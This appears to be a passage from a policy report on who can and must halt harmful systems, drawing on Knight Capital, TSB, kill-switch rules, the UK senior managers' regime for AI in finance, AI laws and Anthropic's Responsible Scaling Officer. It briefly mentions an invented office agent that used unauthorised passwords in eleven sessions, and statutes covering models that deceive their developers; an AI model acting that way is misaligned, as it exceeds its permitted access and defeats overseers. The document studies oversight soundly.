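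Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, nevertheless had to vouch for the firm's controls. Under the SEC's market access rule, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that prevent erroneous orders and trades beyond set financial limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. The SEC found Knight's 2012 certificate defective because it stated that the firm had processes for complying, not that its controls complied. Joyce was reportedly at home recovering from knee surgery when the trading went wrong, and the SEC did not accuse him of knowing about the fault.

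A better certificate in March would not have let anyone know to disconnect the system in August. Naming Joyce as the person who had to order the halt would not have helped much either, because a ten-minute search for him would have cost about $100 million. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. When a system does harm this quickly, the most useful things an executive can do are to set limits beforehand, make them stop the system automatically, and let whoever is watching disconnect it without asking.

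### TSB

The TSB case most resembles the release of an AI system, because the bank was launching complicated software to a deadline and relied on its supplier's word that the software was ready. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was the senior manager responsible for the bank's technology. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), he was accountable for the programme to move TSB's 5.2 million customers from a system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to one built for its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make the bank's services unstable.

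TSB's executives and board relied on Abarca to confirm that the supplier, a Sabadell subsidiary called SABIS, was ready, so he could probably have stopped the launch by refusing to sign. He had run SABIS's Spanish arm until he joined TSB in 2015, so he was vouching for his former company. He could not approve the launch alone, as the board had delegated that decision to a sub-committee, which would authorise an executive team to begin.

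Abarca had plenty of warning. TSB had moved a few services early, including mobile banking and cash machines, and all had run into problems. A report he helped to write in October 2017 found that some faults came from defects the tests had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. That month, the board heard that TSB still could not see all the risks in the service SABIS would run, which depended on 85 other suppliers. In January 2018, the bank's risk team warned that an April launch would depart from three of the 15 principles TSB had adopted to make the move safe.

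In a letter to Abarca on 5 April, SABIS wrote that a few tests were unfinished but that it did not expect them to cause concern, and it cited assurances from three of the four suppliers it considered critical. Most of the suppliers' assurances were also subject to unfinished tasks or tests. On 17 April, Abarca signed a statement for the board with one paragraph about SABIS, which ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the letter.

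TSB switched systems on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Customers' data moved successfully, but online, mobile, telephone and branch banking all failed to some extent. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it. TSB essentially could not go back to the Lloyds system after the switch, so the last useful moment to stop was before the launch.

The PRA fined Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps. It identified several that he had not taken:

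- formally reassessing whether SABIS could do the job after the early services went wrong
- finding out whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances or only collected them
- obtaining an updated confirmation from SABIS and the suppliers before the board met on 18 April, since he knew that some tests had been unfinished
- considering the risks of the whole outsourcing arrangement together, including whether SABIS could run the services that had not yet moved

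All of these are ways of finding out more. The PRA did not say that Abarca should have refused to launch, and did not find him dishonest or reckless. SABIS completed its outstanding tests on 17 April, so a new letter might have raised no concerns, and TSB might have launched on the same day with better documentation. This is process accountability in the sense used in the experiments, and it leads to a halt only if the extra checks uncover the problem and the executive acts on it.

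The PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's income for the year, or £116,600, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. The reduced fine equalled about five and a half weeks of his pay and came five years after the launch.

| Case | What happened to the individuals | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | No prosecutions; in 1997 a civil court blamed two workers who had died in the disaster | No criminal charges; Occidental and its insurers paid $220m to survivors and families |
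| Deepwater Horizon | No charges against Harrell or Kuchta; prosecutors dropped manslaughter charges against Vidrine and Kaluza; Vidrine received probation for a pollution offence and a jury acquitted Kaluza of one | BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to pay $4bn in the criminal case |
| Knight Capital | No SEC action against Joyce | $12m fine, after losses that led to its takeover by a rival |
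| TSB | Abarca fined £81,620 | £48.65m in fines from the two regulators |

The UK regime was the only one of the four arrangements that penalised the named person. In the two oil disasters, courts and prosecutors focused on people who had made specific mistakes on the platform or the rig, because those mistakes were easier to identify than a manager's failure to intervene. The UK penalty was small compared with what another delay could have cost TSB, so an executive comparing the two might still have signed.

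### A switch and someone to press it

Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The UK kept the requirement after leaving the EU.

The same rules require someone designated by senior management to authorise each new algorithm, and each substantial update, before the firm uses it. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for any order. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and compliance staff must always be able to use the kill function themselves or reach someone who can. In Britain, the PRA also expects firms to identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading. The staff who approve or monitor algorithms currently come under the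 Certification Regime.

These rules would have helped Knight, whose staff had neither a procedure nor a single switch. But a kill function cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, so it could not have undone Knight's completed trades. The rules also require a firm to be able to cancel its orders but largely let the firm decide when to do so, so a trader with a switch may still hesitate to use it because a false halt would annoy clients.

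On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, criticising the bank for lacking a control that would have rejected the whole order and for the slow response of the staff monitoring trades. The senior manager responsible for the business played no part in stopping the sale, and the automatic block had prevented more harm than any person did.

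Engineers at an AI developer could carry out the temporary pause described earlier with a similar switch that suspends an agent's access to customers' systems. Suspending an agent is more disruptive than cancelling unfilled orders because customers may have built their work around it. The switch would need a stated trigger, or staff would be reluctant to use it, for the reasons the experiments suggest.

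### When doing nothing means stopping

EU medicines law makes the safer outcome the default, because a manufacturer may not release a batch of medicine until a named expert, called a Qualified Person, certifies it in a register. The Qualified Person certifies that the batch was made and checked in accordance with the law and the product's licence. Every manufacturer must have at least one. The rule dates from 1975, and Britain kept it after Brexit.

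A batch stays in the warehouse until a Qualified Person signs for it, even if that person is ill, unsure or overworked. Delay therefore costs the company money instead of exposing the public to danger, and everyone who wants to sell the batch has a reason to find the missing test result or explain the odd reading. In the invented case of the office agent, by contrast, the people who wanted the agent to keep running could wait, while the safety head had to assemble the evidence.

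Requiring a signature does not guarantee careful checking. TSB's launch also depended on signed statements from its executives, including Abarca. EU law tries to make the certificate more reliable by restricting who may sign it. A Qualified Person normally needs a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a similar subject and practical experience of testing medicines, and the authorities can suspend someone who is facing disciplinary proceedings. But one person can't repeat every test on every batch. Qualified Persons rely on the manufacturer's quality system, on audits of suppliers and sometimes on confirmations from colleagues at other sites, so they can make Abarca's mistake of accepting an assurance without asking what evidence supports it.

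Refusing to release a batch of medicine also costs the company relatively little. Other batches usually stay on sale, and the company may be able to release the withheld batch after an investigation. In the incentive model, this low cost of a false halt means the Qualified Person can justify stopping at a modest probability of danger. An AI developer would lose more by withholding its only flagship model, although it could reduce that loss by keeping the previous version available.

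The Qualified Person's veto also ends when the batch leaves the factory. If patients later fall ill, the medicine stays on sale until somebody decides to recall it. For AI, this design would work best for new models and updates. It would cover a system already in use only if permission had to be renewed regularly, as discussed earlier.

### Looking for halts that worked

Accident reports can be heavily biased towards disasters. Suppose that named managers receive 1,000 serious warnings and stop the system in response to 990 of them. The ten they ignore could lead to ten disasters and ten public inquiries, each describing a manager who waited too long. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that managers never stop the system. Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators know which of the hundreds of signals on an ordinary day mattered.

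Some halts do succeed, however. FABIG, an industry group concerned with fires and explosions, summarises a British study of installation managers conducted after Piper Alpha. The study included interviews with 16 managers who had handled offshore emergencies, to learn what had helped them cope. Those emergencies are all far less well known than Piper Alpha.

TSB originally planned to switch systems on 5 November 2017, and Abarca was instrumental in the decision that September to postpone. The PRA later fined him for relying too readily on his supplier in the same project. In September there was little chance of being ready on time, whereas in April 2018 he had been told in a letter that SABIS was comfortable. Almost a month before it finished working out a new plan, TSB had also announced publicly that the move would take place in the first quarter of 2018, so a second postponement would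 have been more embarrassing than the first.

In one of the best-documented cases, a single regulator kept a dangerous drug off the US market. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and, despite frequent complaints from the company, repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Americans avoided most of the harm because Kelsey kept objecting. Congress then changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the agency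 approved it, which meant that officials no longer had to object repeatedly to keep a drug off the market.

At US military launch sites, a safety officer can destroy a rocket in flight if it threatens people on the ground, using criteria agreed before the launch. On 2 September 2021, the Space Force destroyed the first Firefly Alpha rocket about two and a half minutes after launch from Vandenberg in California, because the rocket had lost control. The officers who make that decision do not work for the rocket's owner, and nobody expects them to weigh its commercial losses against the danger. The rocket was also plainly failing by then, whereas an AI system rarely is when the first warnings appear.

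Kelsey and the Space Force's officers had no revenue to protect, whereas all the named managers in the four disasters did. That contrast is suggestive, although the successes and the failures were both hand-picked. Claymore later provided another example, when Talisman operated the platform and it had five serious leaks in eight weeks. Energy Voice reports that production stopped in August, after leaks in May and June, when the Health and Safety Executive served a notice prohibiting it. The regulator ordered the halt, although Claymore still had an installation manager with the legal authority to shut the platform down.

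## How the UK regime applies to AI in banks and insurers

British rules require a bank to be able to cancel its trading algorithms' orders immediately, but no such rule covers the AI that a bank uses to decide on loans or an insurer uses to decide on claims. For those systems, the UK relies on the SM&CR and other rules that apply to any technology. Several senior managers may be accountable for one AI system, and the rules don't specify which of them should stop it.

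### Who answers for an AI system

The FCA and PRA do not propose AI-specific rules for finance and instead rely on existing ones. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include the SM&CR, rules on outsourcing, resilience and the use of models, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

No senior management function is specific to AI. At many firms, attention will fall first on the chief of operations and the chief risk officer, but Addleshaw Goddard argue that every business head is accountable for AI too. A manager responsible for credit applications, insurance claims or complaints stays responsible when software handles them, and is unlikely to avoid that responsibility by blaming the head of IT. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide by the recruitment firm FD Capital, adds the head of compliance and,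 where AI helps to produce accounts or regulatory returns, the finance chief. Managers may therefore be accountable for AI systems that their statements of responsibilities don't mention.

This makes it hard for a firm to claim afterwards that nobody was responsible. It helps less while a system is going wrong, because four or five people may each leave the decision to stop it to the others.

### A credit model that starts refusing good applicants

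Suppose a bank buys its credit model from a software company that also hosts it. The model decides 20,000 loan applications a month with no human involved, and accepts 60% of them. On 1 March, the supplier installs an update, and the acceptance rate drops to 52%. Most of the extra 1,600 people refused each month would have repaid their loans.

The bank could easily miss that its model was refusing good borrowers. A lender learns that it accepted a bad borrower when the payments stop, but it can't see whether someone it refused would have repaid. Arrears might even fall, which would make the model look better. The early signs would be a lower acceptance rate, more complaints, and a dip in new lending that the sales staff might blame on competitors.

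The duty of responsibility would apply only if the bank had broken a rule. Refusing a good applicant is not a breach in itself, since no bank has to lend to everyone who can repay. But a bank that had no way of noticing the change, or noticed it and did nothing, would probably have broken rules on its systems and its treatment of customers. If the wrong refusals fell mainly on one ethnic group, it might have broken equality law as well. Even if the bank had broken no rule, the regulator could still use the conduct rules against a manager.

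| Person | Likely criticism | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|
| Head of retail lending | Did not respond when the acceptance rate fell | Can send refusals to human staff, but may not control the software |
| Chief of operations | Let the supplier change the model without notice or testing | Can disconnect it, or ask the supplier to restore the old version |
| Chief risk officer | Set no limit that would have triggered a review | Can withdraw approval, if the bank's own policy allows it |
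| Head of compliance | Did not follow up the complaints | Can usually only warn the others |
| Supplier's chief engineer | None under the SM&CR, which does not cover the supplier | Can restore the old version within minutes |

The person who could fix the problem fastest is outside the regime. Inside the bank, the head of lending has the clearest responsibility for the applicants, and the chief of operations the clearest control over the software. If the head of lending suspects the update and the chief of operations wants proof before disturbing a supplier, they are in the same disagreement as the safety head and the product head in the case of the office agent.

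None of the executives would be at fault on the first day if the bank had prepared sensibly for updates. By the end of the month, with the acceptance rate down eight points and no explanation, at least one of them would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps. A regulator would find it harder to establish which executive had failed to take those steps, or on which day.

A manager's authority to stop a system is also of little use if the firm has not kept another way of doing the work. If the head of lending sent every refusal to a human, staff would have 9,600 a month to review. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,400 hours of work, or about 16 full-time underwriters, whom the bank may have stopped employing when it bought the model. The supplier may also have retired the old version. An insurer that switched off a claims tool would have a similar problem, and the halt would also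 harm people waiting for a payout.

UK data protection law lets someone refused entirely by a bank's or insurer's software ask for a human to review the decision. The review can correct that refusal, but it does not stop the firm from using the model.

### Parliament's complaint and the regulators' replies

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough about the risks of AI. The Committee found that financial firms, especially insurers and international banks, had widely adopted AI. It had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, particularly harm to consumers. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it also appears to have heard that uncertainty about personal liability was discouraging some firms from using AI.

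The Committee made three main recommendations. Regulators should run stress tests designed for AI. HM Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", a status that lets regulators supervise important suppliers to the financial system. The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they are accountable for.

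The replies appeared in April in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). FIN's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reports that HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all denied taking a wait-and-see approach and stressed that existing rules already apply to AI. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow summarises their evidence. The Bank pointed to its 2023 principles on model risk, written partly with AI in mind, and to the PRA's decision to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026. The FCA cited a 2024 document explaining how the SM&CR and the Consumer Duty apply to AI. HM Treasury expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during the year.

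The authorities had a good answer to the charge of inactivity, but the Committee's point about senior managers was different. A rule can apply to AI and still leave a manager unsure what it requires. In the credit example, the head of lending clearly must take reasonable steps, but needs to know whether checking the acceptance rate once a month is enough.

Designating the supplier would let regulators make rules for it and give it directions, but would not make its executives senior managers under the SM&CR. A small credit-software company would probably not qualify for designation.

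### The Mills Review

The FCA's Board asked Sheldon Mills, one of the regulator's executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The FCA published the resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, on 6 July 2026. It draws on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and on evidence from firms, consumer groups and technology companies. Its seven recommendations do not bind the Board.

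The Review grades AI systems on a five-level scale, with each level named after the human's role. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, an analysis by Kirk, Toms and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, sets out the levels. The last column below applies them to the invented bank.

| Human's role | How the work is divided | A credit model at this level |
|---|---|---|
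| Operator | AI assists on request | Summarises an applicant's bank statements when an underwriter asks |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Works through the application with the underwriter |
| Consultant | AI leads and the human guides it | Assesses the application and asks the underwriter about unusual income |
| Approver | AI prepares and the human signs off key steps | Drafts refusals for an underwriter to sign |
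| Observer | AI carries out approved actions and the human monitors | Refuses applicants itself while staff watch the figures |

The Review judges the senior managers' regime robust at the first three levels but under growing pressure at the last two, because the systems are opaque and can drift (change in performance over time). Either problem could make it harder to work out which senior manager was really responsible, and harder for that manager to show that they had "meaningful human control" or took reasonable steps.

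The credit model in the example is already at the last level. Lenders have refused people automatically for decades, using scorecards that add up points for factors such as income and past defaults. An analyst can see which item on a scorecard changed, but with a complex AI model from an outside supplier, the bank may see only that more applicants are being refused. So the Review is right that opacity and drift are problems, but some firms will face them well before 2030.

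Signing off each decision may also provide less control than the scale implies. If two underwriters had to sign all 9,600 monthly refusals, they would have about two minutes for each. Kirk and colleagues warn that merely asserting that a person is in the loop is unlikely to satisfy the regime. The drone experiment described earlier supports this concern, since people who could only accept or reject a single suggestion felt less responsible for what followed.

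The Review recommends that the FCA track how far firms move along the scale and clarify what the regime requires once people and software share decisions. It also calls for firms to monitor systems continuously instead of relying on a one-off check. That would help with the credit model, which might have passed a thorough check in January and changed in March.

The Review suggests clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing AI before and after release, but it does not provide the guidance itself. CMS's *The Mills Review*, another law firm's analysis, says that the question of reasonable steps remains open and that the coming SM&CR reforms are not expected to settle it. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the lawyer Matt Gregory reads the Review as predicting that other parts of the framework will come under strain sooner, notably the rules on resilience and on which businesses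 need authorisation.

The Review is more cautious about the FCA's own use of AI. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports the Review's recommendation that the regulator develop its systems to the consultant and approver levels but not the observer level, so that human supervisors stay responsible for key decisions. A public authority has special reasons for such caution, because people must be able to challenge its decisions in court. Still, a bank that lets software refuse loans on its own will be using AI more freely than the Review recommends for the FCA.

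### Whether to create a head of AI

The FCA and PRA told the Treasury Committee that they saw no need for a senior management function dedicated to AI, and the Mills Review does not propose one. Such a function would have advantages, because a supervisor with an urgent question would know whom to call, and a firm could no longer leave AI to whoever was interested in it.

However, AI is spreading through every part of a bank, and a head of AI would not run most of them. If the credit model went wrong, the head of lending could leave the matter to the head of AI, who might have no more power to interrupt lending than the safety head had to withdraw the office agent. The risks also differ greatly between uses. Cormac Bradley, an actuary quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, argues that insurers need different controls for each use.

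Firms have long preferred the existing arrangement. In the Bank of England's *FS2/23*, a 2023 summary of responses to a discussion paper on AI, respondents said that firms' governance and the SM&CR were sufficient. Firms had an interest in saying so, because the alternative was more regulation. The responses to the Mills Review carry somewhat more weight because some came from consumer groups. Kirk and colleagues report that no respondent to that review wanted to change the regime's model of accountability.

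The decision against a new function is sensible on these grounds, but it leaves a gap that the regulators could fill another way. A bank needs to know which existing senior manager decides whether each important AI system keeps running, even if no one person is in charge of all its AI. Addleshaw Goddard suggest that firms consider using their responsibilities maps to show where responsibility for AI lies, and the maps could also record who makes that decision for each system.

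### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published its promised guidance on 19 October 2026, a little over two months before the Committee's deadline. *AI in financial services* (2026) takes its examples from supervision, discussions with industry and the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can test their systems. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA had also surveyed firms online about good and poor practice.

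LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The lawyers advise firms to compare each AI use with the examples in the guidance and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. They note that firms had welcomed the lack of AI-specific rules but found it hard to apply the general ones to new situations.

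O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA sees a risk that firms will depend too heavily on the companies that supply their AI. This warning applies directly to the credit model. Executives could be penalised personally for such reliance. In the TSB case, the PRA fined the bank's technology chief for relying on a supplier's assurance without checking it properly.

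On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers its expectations of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services. It updated the October page on 1 December. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech to accompany the October publication, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. Latham & Watkins say the speech confirmed that the FCA was already implementing the Mills Review's recommendations.

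Firms may soon find out how strictly the FCA will apply the regime to AI. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 companies, and that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow. The figure shows that problems are common, but not how serious they are or whether any senior manager is under investigation.

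David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI has exposed a gap in senior managers' accountability. He thinks the October publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. His criticism is persuasive because the Committee had asked what level of assurance a senior manager needs, and examples don't settle that. A chief of operations who read about a bank that tests every supplier's update on old applications would learn what to do before the next update, but the head of lending would not learn from the same example whether waiting two weeks for an explanation was reasonable.

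The FCA can defend its position as it did in 2019, when bankers asked for more certainty, by saying that no list of steps can cover every situation. A detailed list could also do harm by encouraging managers to complete it and look no further. But a deadline for deciding what to do after a warning would remove much of the doubt without requiring the FCA to foresee every situation.

### Is it fair to blame a manager for an opaque system?

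The law firm Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the case against personal liability with a hypothetical manager who introduces an AI tool in good faith. The tool had tested well, and advisers had explained that it would sometimes behave unexpectedly because of unavoidable limits in the technology. It cuts the average time for a decision from a month to two days. Most customers (95%) get the same outcome as before, much faster, but the tool fails badly for the other 5% and causes serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but thinks the point is still arguable under the current regime.

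The manager may also have had no realistic way of learning more. Suppliers often keep the workings of their models secret, and outside experts are expensive and may have no better access. Jaywing's *The Mills Review*, a consultancy's commentary, similarly complains that lenders bear the risk for technology they do not control.

The regulators hold that a manager's existing duty to control their area covers the AI in it. If a manager objects that a system was too opaque to control, they can reply that the firm chose to buy it, and could have bought a simpler one or used this one for fewer decisions. If opacity were an excuse, firms would have a reason to prefer systems that nobody could explain. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the Mills Review presents personal accountability as a safeguard against firms that pursue growth through AI without adequate oversight.

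Much of this disagreement concerns the decision to introduce a system, and Addleshaw Goddard's argument on that point is convincing. The ban on judging managers with hindsight should protect the manager in their example. The decision to leave a system running is different, because a manager can see that a model is harming people without understanding how it works. The head of lending could see that the updated credit model refused more applicants, but could not explain why. A model's opacity is a good excuse for not predicting its first failures, but a poor excuse for letting them continue.

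A gradual decline is a harder case. If the acceptance rate fell by a fifth of a percentage point every week, no single week would look alarming, but after ten months the bank would be refusing as many good applicants as in the original example. A manager could reasonably miss that without a fixed reference point, such as the acceptance rate on the day the bank approved the model. Setting one would be an easy and obvious reasonable step.

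The claim that personal liability slows adoption is based mainly on what the industry told the Committee, which also found that adoption was already significant. Liability probably does cause some delay, and that delay harms some customers, such as those in Addleshaw Goddard's example who would still wait a month for a decision. But uncertainty about reasonable steps seems likely to delay the approval of new systems more than it speeds up the withdrawal of old ones, as the FCA's 2019 interviews with banks suggested. Clearer standards for withdrawal could therefore improve safety without slowing adoption.

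### Who may switch a system off

A senior manager's duties under the SM&CR imply that the manager should have some way to stop a harmful system, but no rule requires this for AI in general. The Treasury Committee's recommendations concern accountability and assurance, and the authorities' replies refer to existing rules. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the Mills Review, employees are expected to become supervisors who monitor AI and intervene when necessary. Neither that summary nor the one by Kirk and colleagues mentions a recommendation to give a named manager the power to switch off a system, and Latham & Watkins do not list one among the key points of the October publication.

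Under the Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk, banks should put a senior manager in overall charge of model risk and consider restricting a model's use when checks reveal serious deficiencies. The principles apply mainly to larger banks and do not cover insurers. Each bank decides who may impose a restriction and how quickly.

Kirk and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise firms to write down what the person overseeing an AI system is supposed to do, when that person can intervene and how staff should escalate a problem. They also recommend controls that trigger when a system moves outside its expected range, and a review of contracts with AI suppliers.

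A bank could do all of this under the present rules. The head of lending's statement of responsibilities could include the power to suspend automatic refusals without anyone else's agreement. The bank could set an alarm for any week when the acceptance rate moved by more than three percentage points, and require the head of lending to record a decision within two working days. The contract could require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the previous version ready for 90 days. With those arrangements, the bank in the example could have restored the old model in the second week of March, before anyone had worked out what was wrong with the new one.

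## Named officers in AI laws and at AI developers

British regulators can punish a bank's executive for mishandling a credit model, but the people who run the company that built the model usually have no comparable duty. Although several AI and technology laws single out individuals, none of the eight sets of rules below both gives a named person the power to halt a system and penalizes that person for failing to use that power.

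California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act covers those developers as well as organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. An accompanying voluntary code sets out in more detail what developers should do. China relies largely on its cybersecurity law, and the US government has rules for its own agencies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act covers self-driving cars, and its Online Safety Act covers social media, search engines and some AI chatbots.

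| Rules | Do they name an individual? | Can that person halt the system? | Personal sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Only as a point of contact | No | None |
| EU AI Act | Human overseers, for high-risk uses only | Yes, they must be able to interrupt it | None in the Act itself |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Executives responsible for managing risk | Not expressly | None |
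| China's Cybersecurity Law | A person responsible for network security | Not expressly | Fine of up to 1 million yuan |
| US federal chief AI officers | Yes, one at each agency | Partly, by revoking a waiver | None specific to the role |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes, for safety information | No, but the regulator can suspend approval | Prison, over false or withheld information |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, if the regulator asks | No, but a court can restrict the service | Prison, over failures to provide information |

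### How the laws divide responsibility

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The framework must cover "internal governance practices", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), but the company decides whether to put any one person in charge. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), applies to the developer and not to its executives. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

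SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have gone much further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement of compliance every year. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, notes that SB 53 is narrower than proposals that would have mandated a "kill switch".

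New York amended its AI law to remove a requirement that developers designate senior personnel responsible for oversight. The requirement was in the version signed in December 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a developer to name only a first, second and third point of contact for officials' questions. The developer can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm.

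Both states penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a framework required the developer's safety officer to decide within 24 hours of an alert, the company could be penalised when the officer missed that deadline. This gives developers a good reason to leave such precise rules out of their frameworks.

In the invented case, the developer would probably not have to report the office agent's eleven sessions with unauthorised passwords to either state. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but such an incident must involve death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

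The EU's AI Act gives individuals more practical power, but mostly at the organisations that use AI. A company that uses AI for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. These rules start to apply later than those for general-purpose models. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

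The EU's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a British bank's responsibilities map. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, agree to make suitable executives, such as the heads of research and product, responsible for managing the most serious risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run the business that creates the risk. This protects the risk officer's independence, but it may leave the decision to stop a system with the executives who have the most to lose from stopping it.

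In 2022, China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for data violations, and fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine for "directly responsible" individuals to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). But regulators mostly apply that label after a violation, so it does less than a UK statement of responsibilities to establish in advance who should stop a system.

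In the United States, every major federal agency must have a chief AI officer. Under the White House budget office's rules of April 2025, an agency must stop using a high-impact AI system that lacks certain safeguards, such as testing before use. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing and can revoke the waiver at any time. So the officer's clearest individual power is to let a system keep running without a safeguard, although revoking a waiver could force the system to stop.

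Both British acts tie criminal liability to information. A self-driving company must nominate a person responsible for the information it gives regulators, and that person can be prosecuted if the company withholds safety information or gives false information. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager to ensure that it answers an information request. The manager can be imprisoned for up to two years for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent certain offences, such as the company giving false answers. These duties are easier to enforce than a duty to stop something in time, for the same reasons that disclosure cases are common under the SM&CR. However, an executive could fully comply with them while a dangerous system kept running.

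### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Among frontier developers, Anthropic comes closest to having a named executive for halt decisions, through a post it created voluntarily. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risk. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, ensures that safety work has enough resources, handles reports that staff have broken the policy, and decides how to interpret the policy.

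The officer shares the most important decision with the chief executive. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the two of them make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and no rules on whom the officer reports to, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. Unless Anthropic has such rules elsewhere, the chief executive may be able to replace an officer who keeps refusing to approve a model.

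Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of these decisions afterwards. They must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create. The Trust can also demand an outside review. Anthropic has announced that directors appointed by the Trust now form a majority of the board, so people without a financial stake in the company chose most of the directors, who together could overrule its chief executive. But the board meets too rarely to handle individual alerts as they come in.

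According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder probably has more influence over colleagues than a hired compliance officer and is harder to push aside. A co-founder may also own many shares, which makes a false halt more expensive for them, as in the incentive model.

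The first version of Anthropic's policy had a much firmer trigger. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", though the company had always been able to revise them.

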